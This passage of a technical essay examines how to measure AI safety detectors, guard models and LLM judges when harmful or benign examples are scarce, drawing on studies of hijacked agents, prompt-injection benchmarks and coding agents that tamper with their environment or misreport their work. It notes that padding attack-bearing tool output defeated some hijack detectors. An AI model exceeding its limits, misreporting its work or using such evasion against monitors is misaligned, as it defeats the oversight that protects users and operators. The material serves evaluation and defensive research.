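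Their tests on four real datasets, with groups defined by sex or race, gave mixed results when the groups had similar base rates. When the base rates differed more, AUPRC favored the group with the higher rate. The same mechanism could affect a guard model that serves several languages. If attacks are much more common in English, tuning the guard by its overall AUPRC could improve it mainly for English.

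A team facing rare attacks needs to know about precision, which AUROC doesn't measure, as supporters of AUPRC point out. But AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall, including levels at which the team would never operate. Once the team has chosen a threshold, the precision at that threshold is more useful than either AUPRC or AUROC.

### Average precision at a chosen base rate

AUPRC values from test sets with different base rates aren't comparable, but an evaluator can correct for this. Abbasi and colleagues use a calibrated average precision from a 2020 paper by Siblini and colleagues. It replaces the precision at each threshold with the precision that the detector would have at a chosen reference base rate, π₀:

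calibrated average precision = Σ [TPR(k) − TPR(k − 1)] × precision(k; π₀)

Here, k indexes the thresholds from highest to lowest, and precision(k; π₀) comes from the Bayes formula. At a reference prevalence of 2%, detector B gets 0.142 on both the mostly harmful set and the mirrored one, provided its measured error rates are the same on each.

Another way to imitate a low attack rate is to discard most of the attacks. The AgentDrift test has 825 benign sessions, so an attack rate of 2% would leave only about 17 hijacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the interval for the combined model was 2.46 times as wide as the one from the calibrated measure, which uses all 831 hijacked sessions.

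| Detector | AUROC | Calibrated AP at 1% | at 2% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 |
| Behavioral model | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 |

AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the behavioral model but a lower calibrated average precision at every attack rate in the table. Error rates at a fixed threshold help explain this difference. When Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold the same way as the others, AlignmentCheck had a recall of 0.769 and a precision of 0.083 at a 2% attack rate. The behavioral model had a slightly higher recall of 0.795 but a lower precision of 0.054.

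A team that wants to catch about three quarters of hijacks would therefore be better off with AlignmentCheck, which also has the higher AUROC. The behavioral model has the higher average precision, so it must put fewer benign sessions among those it ranks most suspicious. A team that can investigate only the top few alerts would prefer it.

Calibration corrects for the test set's mix of harmful and benign prompts, but it can't make up for having too few benign ones. On the mostly harmful set, the measured false-positive rate jumps from 0% to 5% when the threshold drops below the score of the highest-scoring benign prompt. At a reference base rate of 2% and a recall of 90%, that one prompt lowers precision from 1 to 0.27.

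### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Measuring precision requires benign items, but an attack-only benchmark is enough to estimate how often harmful requests will get through. The expected number of failures per request is the share of requests that are harmful, π, times the share of those that the system fails to stop. For a detector, this is π × (1 − TPR), which doesn't involve the false-positive rate.

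Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose this weighting for tests of language models. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Such a proportion gives equal importance to requests that users make constantly and requests that they almost never make. Their alternative is:

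calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real conversations

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and the prevalence comes from the WildChat conversations. The results below are for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
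| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(The summary table in the paper swaps some values between the last two categories. The figures here follow its detailed results.)

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the expected number of failures differs by a factor of nearly ten, mainly because users ask for sexual content much more often. Yu and colleagues note that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This holds within a category, because the weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when we add categories together. Claude 3 Opus has a higher overall refusal rate on the benchmark than Haiku (84.4% against 82.7%), but it refuses fewer requests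 for sexual content. Across these four categories, its expected failures are about 20,000 per million queries, compared with about 12,800 for Haiku.

The figures are rough estimates of exposure. They assume that a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, most of which a language model wrote. The benchmark also scores ambiguous responses separately, so some responses that don't count as refusals may be harmless. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample and present the results as a demonstration of how much prevalence can matter.

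Frequency also doesn't measure severity. Eleven bad answers about self-harm could do more damage than thousands of sexual stories. In a separate test of how models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues weight failures by exposure and severity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%. That estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two models would learn more from the unweighted failure rates.

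## Which measures keep their meaning when one class is almost absent?

Recall and the false-positive rate keep their meaning best. Each uses only one class (positives for recall, negatives for the false-positive rate), so an evaluator can still measure one of them on a single-class set. A measure that combines the two rates needs items of both classes, and most of its uncertainty comes from the smaller class.

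### One rate and its interval

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of solutions. Each pair has two solutions to the same task, one with misbehavior and one without. The paper reports the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false-positive rate separately. Readers can use these rates to calculate balanced accuracy, or precision at any base rate, but they couldn't recover the rates from a combined score. With 1,505 items in each class, a rate of 10% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

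A rate from 20 items needs an interval next to it. Detector B flags 2 of the 20 benign prompts in the mostly harmful set. The textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −3% to 23%, which includes impossible values. Two other intervals avoid this:

- The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval starts at the true rate that would produce two or more false alarms 2.5% of the time, and ends at the rate that would produce two or fewer 2.5% of the time. For B, it runs from 1.2% to 31.7%.
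- The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, using the standard error that p itself implies, √[p(1 − p) / n]. For B, it runs from 2.8% to 30.1%.

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. Either interval is fine for a published result. With both, B could be blocking anywhere from one harmless prompt in 35 to almost one in three.

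Running the detector again on the same items doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few of them. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a language model rechecks a scanner's alerts and filters out 10 of 21 false ones, or 48%. The paper reports a 95% interval of 19% to 76%. Three repeated runs gave the same rate, which rules out randomness in the model, but they added no new alerts. The paper estimates that reliably detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points would take about 200 false alerts.

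### What zero errors can support

Suppose a detector's true error rate is p. The probability that it gets through n independent items without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A detector that makes no errors on 100 items could still have an error rate of 2.95%.

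The limit depends on the confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses 90% confidence, which lowers the limit for 100 items to 2.3%. For the same 100 items, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.6%. A paper that reports a limit should therefore include the confidence level and whether the limit is one-sided.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the bound to attack-only tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. The paper also calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark.

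By the same arithmetic, the two versions of Qwen3Guard that caught all 239 HarmBench prompts could still miss up to 1.2% of similar ones.

The bound assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, tested a signal detector on 20 components that had no real signal and got no false detections. The upper limit on the false-detection rate was 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance set in advance. Counting each component once per operating regime gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive. Paraphrases of a benign prompt raise the same problem, since ten versions of one prompt carry less information than ten separate prompts.

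Low false-positive rates need many benign items. At a base rate of 1%, B would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real. To support that claim at the 95% level, an evaluator needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.009) ≈ 332 benign items with no false alarms

One false alarm raises the requirement to about 530 items, and two raise it to about 700. A detector's true false-alarm rate also has to be well below 0.9% for it to pass reliably. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no false alarms on 332 items only 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 72% of the time.

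### Balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation and kappa

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any detector that always gives the same answer, and 0.90 for B on both example sets. As with AUROC, B's standard error on the mostly harmful set is 3.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 20 benign prompts. Balanced accuracy is undefined on a set with only one class. Code that skips the missing class returns the recall on the other class, so detector A, which flags everything, gets a perfect score on a set that contains only attacks.

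The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the detector's decisions and the labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. If q is the share of items that the detector flags, then:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between decisions and labels, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

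On the mostly harmful set, B agrees with 90% of the labels and flags 88.4% of the prompts. Chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.884 + 0.02 × 0.116, or 0.869, so kappa is 0.031 / 0.131, or 0.24.

The next table adds an invented detector E, which flags 40% of harmful prompts and never raises a false alarm.

| Detector | Test set | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any with both classes | 0.50 | Undefined | 0 |
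| B | Even split | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | Mostly harmful | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| B | Mirrored | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| E | Even split | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E | Mostly harmful | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| E | Mirrored | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over accuracy and F1, and with Toetsch (2021) they also recommend it over balanced accuracy, because a detector gets a high MCC only if its recall, specificity and precision are all high and few of the items it passes are harmful. On the mirrored set, only 16% of B's alarms are real, which lowers its MCC to 0.35 even though its balanced accuracy is 0.90. Swapping the positive class doesn't change the MCC, and constant answers get no credit.

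A drawback of MCC is that it depends on the base rate of the test set. B's coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.35 although its error rates are the same. The ranking of detectors can change too, with E well above B on the mirrored set and well below it on the mostly harmful one. Each ranking makes sense if the set resembles real use, but the mix in a benchmark usually reflects how its designers collected the items. On the mostly harmful set, B's coefficient is low because only 18 of the 116 prompts it passes are benign, which hardly matters to a service where nearly all prompts are benign.

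An evaluator can calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) at the expected base rate, as with precision, but precision and recall at that rate are more useful because they separate false alarms from misses. MCC works best as a check for near-constant answers within a single test set and is a poor way to compare results from sets with different class proportions.

### Agreement with an automated judge

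Many safety evaluations use a language model as a judge to label replies or agent records. Researchers validate the judge by comparing its labels with human ones, often using kappa. *AdversaBench* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, notes that people usually call a kappa above 0.8 strong agreement. A judge with B's error rates would get a kappa of 0.80 if half the items were violations, but only 0.24 if 2% were.

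If almost all labels are the same, two raters agree most of the time by chance, so the expected chance agreement, Pₑ, is close to 1. Kappa then divides one small difference by another, and a few disagreements can lower it sharply. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this kappa paradox in 1990.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one class is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests judges of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, and uses kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa is robust to class imbalance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because the validation sets are skewed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports kappa alongside raw agreement because judges in some settings almost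 always answer "no" to a question.

A constant judge gets a kappa of 0, but kappa still depends on how common each label is, which makes it difficult to compare across criteria. In the psychosis study, kappa for individual criteria ranges from 0.34 to 1.00. Some of that spread could arise because the replies meet some criteria more often than others.

A low kappa can also be a correct warning. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checking whether models had described their work faithfully agreed with the human labels on 102 of 105 responses. But it had labeled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Its kappa of 0 correctly reflects that it showed no ability to detect inaccuracies.

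The alternatives to kappa in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* would hide this failure. For two labels, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2Pₒ − 1, which only rescales the raw agreement Pₒ. Gwet's AC1 replaces kappa's chance term with 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' shares of positive labels. When labels are nearly constant, m is close to 0 or 1, so this term is close to 0 and AC1 barely corrects for chance. The judge that missed every inaccuracy would get a PABAK of 0.94 and an AC1 of 0.97. These measures can show that two human annotators reach the same labels, but high scores on them aren't evidence that a judge can find rare violations.

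In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Google's Gemini-3-Flash agreed well with human annotators on improper file reading, with a kappa of 0.85. For two rarer violations, tampering with the environment and exhausting resources, kappa was −0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes the two low values largely to the kappa paradox.

Suppose a human and a judge each flag 2 of 200 records as violations. If they flag different records, they agree on 98% of the set, but kappa is −0.01. If they share one flagged record, kappa is 0.49, so the rarity of violations doesn't by itself explain a kappa near zero. A kappa slightly below zero means that the judge was no more likely to flag the violations people had found than any other record. Raw agreement stays high because violations are rare, so it doesn't show that the judge works.

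*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracy along with the figures needed to interpret it. Its judge matched the human label for safety risk on 72.2% of 54 items, but always answering "no risk" would have matched 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14 (interval −0.09 to 0.33), and the judge labeled none of the 11 risky items correctly.

By the zero-event bound, finding none of 11 risky items puts the judge's recall below 24% at the 95% level, if the human labels are right. The other judge missed all three inaccuracies, but with so few items its recall could still be as high as 63%. A validation study should therefore report the number of human-labeled violations, how many of them the judge found, and its false alarms, rather than rely on high agreement or a low kappa alone.

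### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 1% of benign items, then measures recall. Random scores would get a recall of about 1%. A company willing to block 1% of harmless requests can use this measure to estimate what share of attacks its guard would catch. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that it can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly.

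Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can differ widely between detectors with almost equal AUROC. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to recognize high-stakes conversations. Two of the probes had AUROC values of 0.962 and 0.968 on a test set with 500 items per class. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detected 40% of high-stakes items and the second 68%.

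Bajwa and Poesio are right to print "n/a" for this measure when a test set has fewer than 100 negatives. One of their deception sets, AI Liar, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. The classes are balanced, but with only 27 honest replies, each false alarm adds 3.7 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so a rate of 1% is unattainable. The best probe has an AUROC of 0.992 on this set, which could easily lead a reader to assume that it would also work at a strict threshold.

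One hundred negatives are enough to set a false positive rate of 1%, but too few to estimate it precisely. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 benign items, the detector flags exactly 1% of that sample. Across repeated samples of 100, the true false positive rate on new items of the same kind would average about 1%, but 95% of the time it would fall between 0.03% and 3.6%.

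*BioFirewall* (2026) screens AI-designed genetic sequences for biosecurity risks. On 100 harmful and 100 benign sequences, its classifier has an AUROC of 0.992, but its recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is 0.630, with an interval from 0.450 to 0.977. The full test set has 362 benign sequences, so the attainable rates nearest 1% are 0.83% (three false alarms), where recall is 0.710, and 1.10% (four), where it is 0.720. A paper should state the rate it actually reached, as this one does.

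Large samples of ordinary traffic solve the counting problem. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the threshold of each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts, excluding conversations that WildChat marks as toxic, and kept these thresholds fixed when testing the monitors on harmful requests. Karne also repeated the test at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The table shows how many of 344 harmful requests each of four guards let through. The protected model refuses these requests when the wording is blunt but answers them when it is softer.

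| Guard | Missed at 0.1% FPR | Missed at 1% FPR | Missed at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 108 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 |

The best guard depends on the share of benign prompts it is allowed to flag. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard misses the fewest harmful requests when that share is 1% but comes third at 10%. One reason is that its scores bunch together near 1, and the loosest threshold Karne could set flagged only 7.2% of benign prompts. At the 1% setting, the threshold is so close to 1 that numerical noise changes some verdicts, so he used a majority vote over three runs.

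With 10,000 benign prompts, the source of the prompts matters far more than sampling error. A threshold that flags 100 of them would flag between about 0.8% and 1.2% of similar prompts. But when Karne applied the same thresholds to benign prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts raised the number of requests that Qwen3Guard missed from 245 to 330.

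Labeling errors also matter more at strict settings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a guard may flag only 10 of the 10,000 prompts labeled benign. If the toxicity filter had missed 10 harmful prompts and a good guard ranked them highest, they would account for all 10 allowed false positives. The threshold would then be too high, and the guard's measured recall would be lower than its true recall.

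### Brier score and log loss

Some detectors output a probability of harm, which evaluators can score directly with the Brier score or log loss. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. Log loss is the average over all items of −ln(p) for harmful items and −ln(1 − p) for benign ones.

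Brier score and log loss both look excellent on near-constant labels, even for a forecast that ignores the items. If a detector gives every prompt the base rate, π, its Brier score is π(1 − π), which falls from 0.25 on an even split to 0.0196 on either example set. Its log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.098.

A skill score corrects for this by comparing the detector with the base-rate forecast:

skill = 1 − (detector's score / score of the base-rate forecast)

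Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for the base-rate forecast and negative for anything worse. Suppose B gives a 90% probability of harm to the prompts it flags and 10% to those it passes. These probabilities are correct on an even split, where B's Brier skill is 0.64. The table shows the results on the mirrored set, where 2% of prompts are harmful.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill | Log loss | Log-loss skill |
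|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every prompt | 0.0200 | −0.02 | Infinite | Minus infinity |
| 2% for every prompt | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.098 | 0 |
| B, with 90% or 10% | 0.0900 | −3.59 | 0.325 | −2.32 |
| B, recalibrated to 15.5% or 0.2% | 0.0172 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 0.34 |

B's original probabilities are much worse than the base-rate forecast because they are calibrated for data in which harm is common. Recalibrating them for a base rate of 2% makes the skill positive without changing how B ranks the prompts. These scores therefore depend on both how well the detector separates the classes and how well its probabilities fit the base rate. A team that acts on the probabilities needs to know both, but the fit to the base rate is irrelevant when comparing detectors that will each get a new threshold.

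Log loss also has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. A constant forecast of 0% is right about 98% of prompts, but its log loss is infinite because it gives harm zero probability on the 20 harmful ones. On a single-class set, a constant forecast that gives that class 100% probability gets a perfect score on both measures. This is also the base-rate forecast, so skill is undefined for a perfect detector and minus infinity for any other.

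### The measures compared

In the table below, the second and third columns cover an absent class, the fourth covers a class with too few items, and the fifth covers a class that makes up a small share of the items. "No" in the last column assumes that the kinds of items within each class stay the same.

| Measure | Only harmful items | Only benign items | If the rarer class has few items | Depends on the base rate? |
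|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Defined | Undefined | Imprecise if harmful items are few | No |
| False-positive rate | Undefined | Defined | Imprecise if benign items are few | No |
| Accuracy | Equals recall | Equals specificity | Reflects mostly the larger class | Yes |
| Precision | 1 if the detector flags anything | 0 if the detector flags anything | Imprecise if harmful items are few, close to 1 for most detectors if benign items are few | Yes |
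| F1 | Depends on recall alone | 0 if the detector flags anything | Imprecise if harmful items are few, barely affected by false alarms if benign items are few | Yes |
| Macro-F1 | Depends on software settings | Depends on software settings | Imprecise | Yes |
| AUROC | Undefined | Undefined | Imprecise | No |
| AUPRC | Always 1 | Undefined | Imprecise if harmful items are few, close to 1 for most detectors if benign items are few | Yes, unless recalculated for a stated base rate |
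| Balanced accuracy | Undefined | Undefined | Imprecise | No |
| Matthews correlation | Undefined | Undefined | Imprecise | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | 0, or undefined for a perfect detector | 0, or undefined for a perfect detector | Imprecise | Yes |
| Recall at a fixed FPR | Undefined | Undefined | Imprecise, and low rates are unattainable if benign items are few | No |
| Brier score and log loss | Defined, but a constant forecast can be perfect | Defined, but a constant forecast can be perfect | Look good for a constant forecast, while skill is imprecise | Yes |

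## Can the missing class be added?

An evaluator can add the missing class only by finding new items. Copying or reweighting existing items changes the base rate but adds no evidence. Taking items from another dataset adds evidence, but a detector may then score well by telling the two datasets apart rather than by recognizing harm.

### Resampling and reweighting

Detector B flags 2 of the 20 benign prompts in the mostly harmful set. If the evaluator includes each benign prompt 49 times, the set has 980 benign and 980 harmful prompts, and B flags 98 of the benign ones. The measured false-positive rate is still 10%, but software that treats the copies as separate prompts gives a 95% interval of 8.3% to 12.0%. The correct interval, based on the 20 distinct prompts, is 2.8% to 30.1%.

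The error is worse if B happens to flag none of the 20. The enlarged set then shows no false alarms on 980 prompts, which seems to rule out a rate above 0.3%, but the 20 prompts only rule out a rate above 14%.

Giving each benign prompt a weight of 49 has the same effect without the copies. Survey statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

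With 980 prompts weighted 1 and 20 weighted 49, the effective sample size is 1,960² / 49,000, or about 78, so the 1,000 reweighted prompts give an estimate about as precise as 78 equally weighted ones would. Reweighting is still useful for estimating a score at a different base rate, as long as the confidence interval reflects the original counts.

Paraphrases and disguised versions of a prompt are a partial exception, because a detector can treat them differently from the original. Oblakov and colleagues applied eight disguises, such as typing Russian with the wrong keyboard layout, to 450 benign requests. Their guard flagged 13.9% of the 3,599 usable rows. The standard error of that rate would be 0.6 percentage points if the rows were independent, and 1.6 points if the guard always classified all eight versions of a request the same way.

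The true value probably lies between the two. If the verdicts on m versions of a request have a correlation of ρ, then n rows are equivalent to about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,599 rows would be equivalent to about 800. The rows show how the guard handles disguises, but they cover no more subjects than the original 450 requests.

### Borrowing the class from another dataset

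If an evaluator adds ordinary chat messages to an attack-only set such as HarmBench, AUROC can be computed, but every pair consists of one message from each source. The sources may differ in length, spelling, tone or formatting, and a detector that responds to any of these can get a high AUROC. No statistical adjustment can determine whether a high score comes from recognizing attacks or from differences between the sources, because all the attacks come from one source and all the ordinary messages from the other.

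Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found this problem in a published benchmark. They audited six benchmarks that test whether models can judge if a request is safe in the situation shown in an image. In the chat part of one, MSSBench, each request comes with a safe and an unsafe photograph. For example, a user asks how to photograph moving trains, and the photograph places them either above a rail yard or on the track.

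The safe photographs came from COCO, a standard image collection, and the unsafe ones from web searches. The web images tend to be larger. Labeling an image unsafe if its longest side is over 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the 1,200 cases right without using the content of the image. Of seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%.

Mixing sources can also make a detector look worse. Barrios and Barrios combined MOSSBench, which has 300 safe and 244 unsafe items, with 167 items from SIUO, all unsafe. Of the 14 open models they scored, 13 rated the SIUO items as safer than MOSSBench's unsafe items, and 13 had a lower AUROC on the combined set than on MOSSBench alone, even though their ability to judge the original items hadn't changed. For Qwen3.5-2B, AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.605.

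A benchmark built by a single team can have the same fault if its two classes come from different processes. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors of hijacked agents on AgentDrift's synthetic records and tested them on AgentDojo's recorded runs. They also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo runs and tested them on AgentDojo runs with new user tasks. The step model in the table is a small neural network that uses numerical summaries of each step's text.

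| Detector | AUROC within AgentDrift | AUROC within AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral model | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Step model | 0.998 | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Text model | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

The text model is almost perfect within each benchmark, but close to chance when trained on one and tested on the other. Much of this is due to the attacks' fixed wording. Five attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised runs and in none of its benign ones, so searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so they are evidence of an attempted attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it. Scores on the main test set don't measure how well a detector separates successful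 attacks from failed ones, because the benign runs in that set contain no attacks.

GPT-4o supplied most of the compromised runs, so Abbasi and colleagues checked whether the mix of models could explain the failure. When they reweighted these runs to match the mix in the benign runs, the combined model's AUROC rose only from 0.473 to 0.486, so the mix is not the main cause. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a compromised run, and Abbasi and colleagues could not determine which of these differences matters most.

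Abbasi and colleagues did not train AlignmentCheck on either benchmark, but it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, so the runs contain a signal that a detector can use without learning the benchmark's wording. That figure may be too high, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo.

Even a routine cleaning step can make the classes differ. Abbasi and colleagues dropped runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 38% of the benign runs but only 3% of the compromised ones. Among the remaining runs, run length alone separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.675.

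### Checking for shortcuts

A simple classifier that uses only surface features can reveal a shortcut. For text, the features might be length, punctuation and common phrases. Barrios and Barrios used file properties such as image dimensions, file size and JPEG quality. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.879 on MSSBench chat and at most 0.601 on the other benchmarks for which they report it. They kept related cases together when they split the data, so the classifier couldn't score well by memorizing one half of a pair.

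A high score for the simple classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular detector uses it. To test that, an evaluator can change only the suspicious feature. Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench chat image to the same dimensions and tested the two open models that had ranked the photographs best. AUROC barely changed, from 0.859 to 0.846 for Qwen3.5-2B and from 0.860 to 0.853 for LFM2.5-VL-3B, so these two models evidently weren't relying on image size.

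The detectors trained on AgentDrift, where hijacked sessions tend to have short tool outputs, did badly on the same kind of test. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried each attack, the combined model's recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033 and the sequence model's from 0.682 to 0. An attacker who controls that output could also add the characters, but the study didn't test whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

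A low score for the simple classifier is weaker evidence, since the classifier uses only the features someone thought to include. Barrios and Barrios released a corrected version of MSSBench chat with 88 of the 600 pairs, chosen so that the images match in size and the file-property classifier fails. The size rule falls to 50% on these pairs. But when they retrained the classifier on the corrected set, its AUROC was 0.597, so a weak trace of the source probably remains.

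Evaluators who train their own detector can test it more strictly by holding out whole datasets. They train the detector on some datasets and test it on another, which must contain both classes. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study by Fomin of classifiers for malicious prompts, in which ordinary cross-validation on pooled datasets overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with holding out whole datasets.

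A poor result on the new source can also mean that the detector's features are too weak for that source, not just that the detector fails to transfer. Training the same kind of detector within the new source helps to separate these explanations. The text model scores 0.996 when trained within AgentDojo, so its 0.520 when trained elsewhere is a clear failure to transfer. The behavioral model reaches only 0.741 when trained within AgentDojo, so its features are part of the problem.

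For a finished guard model, an evaluator can calculate AUROC within each source and average the results. This compares harmful items only with benign items from the same source, so it works only if every source contains both.

### Matched pairs

One way to get both classes from the same process is to write a benign counterpart for each harmful item. XSTest's questions about killing a Python process and killing a person come close to this. Oblakov and colleagues match items more loosely, by subject. Their Russian sets compare harmful requests about drugs with benign ones about pharmacology, and fascist content with the history of fascism. A guard that reacts only to the subject would wrongly flag many of the benign items.

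On 17 such subject pairs, Oblakov and colleagues' guard flagged 8.2% of 3,740 benign items and missed 4.4% of 3,740 harmful ones. It flagged a much larger share of benign replies about cybercrime, 37.3%. The team wrote these sets and used them during development, so the overall rates may be too favorable.

Matching controls only the features that both halves of a pair share. The pairs in MSSBench chat share a request, but their photographs came from different sources, so image size became a clue to the label. In HoliSafe, another of the six audited benchmarks, each pair shares an image but has different requests. One model reached an AUROC of 0.914 on HoliSafe without seeing the images, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model understood the scene.

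Pairs also allow a new score, the share of pairs in which the unsafe item ranks above its safe twin. This can be much higher than accuracy, as the results on the 600 MSSBench chat pairs show:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scene ranked above its safe twin | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| AUROC over all cases | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy at the best single threshold | 79.0% | 79.1% |
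| Accuracy at the model's own threshold | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Both scenes in a pair judged correctly | 40.0% | 47.8% |

The same scores can give different results for ranking within pairs, AUROC and accuracy. Suppose the safe scene scores 1 and the unsafe scene scores 2 in one pair, and they score 5 and 6 in another. The unsafe scene ranks higher in both pairs, so ranking within pairs is perfect. But the unsafe scene that scores 2 ranks below the safe scene that scores 5, so AUROC is 0.75. No single threshold gets more than three of the four scenes right, and a threshold of 0 gets only two right because it flags everything.

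Barrios and Barrios write the gap between pair ranking, R, and accuracy at the model's own threshold, A, as three parts. A* is the accuracy at the best single threshold:

R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC)

For Qwen3.5-2B, the three parts are 9.3, 6.9 and 2.1 percentage points after rounding. A better threshold could recover the first. The second comes from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes. The third comes from order that exists only within pairs, which a deployed guard can't use because it receives one request without its twin.

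The two models have almost the same AUROC but make opposite errors. At its own threshold, Qwen3.5-2B flags 42.2% of unsafe scenes and 2.7% of safe ones, while LFM2.5-VL-3B flags 89.2% and 43.5%. Reporting only pair ranking would hide this difference, which an operator would notice immediately.

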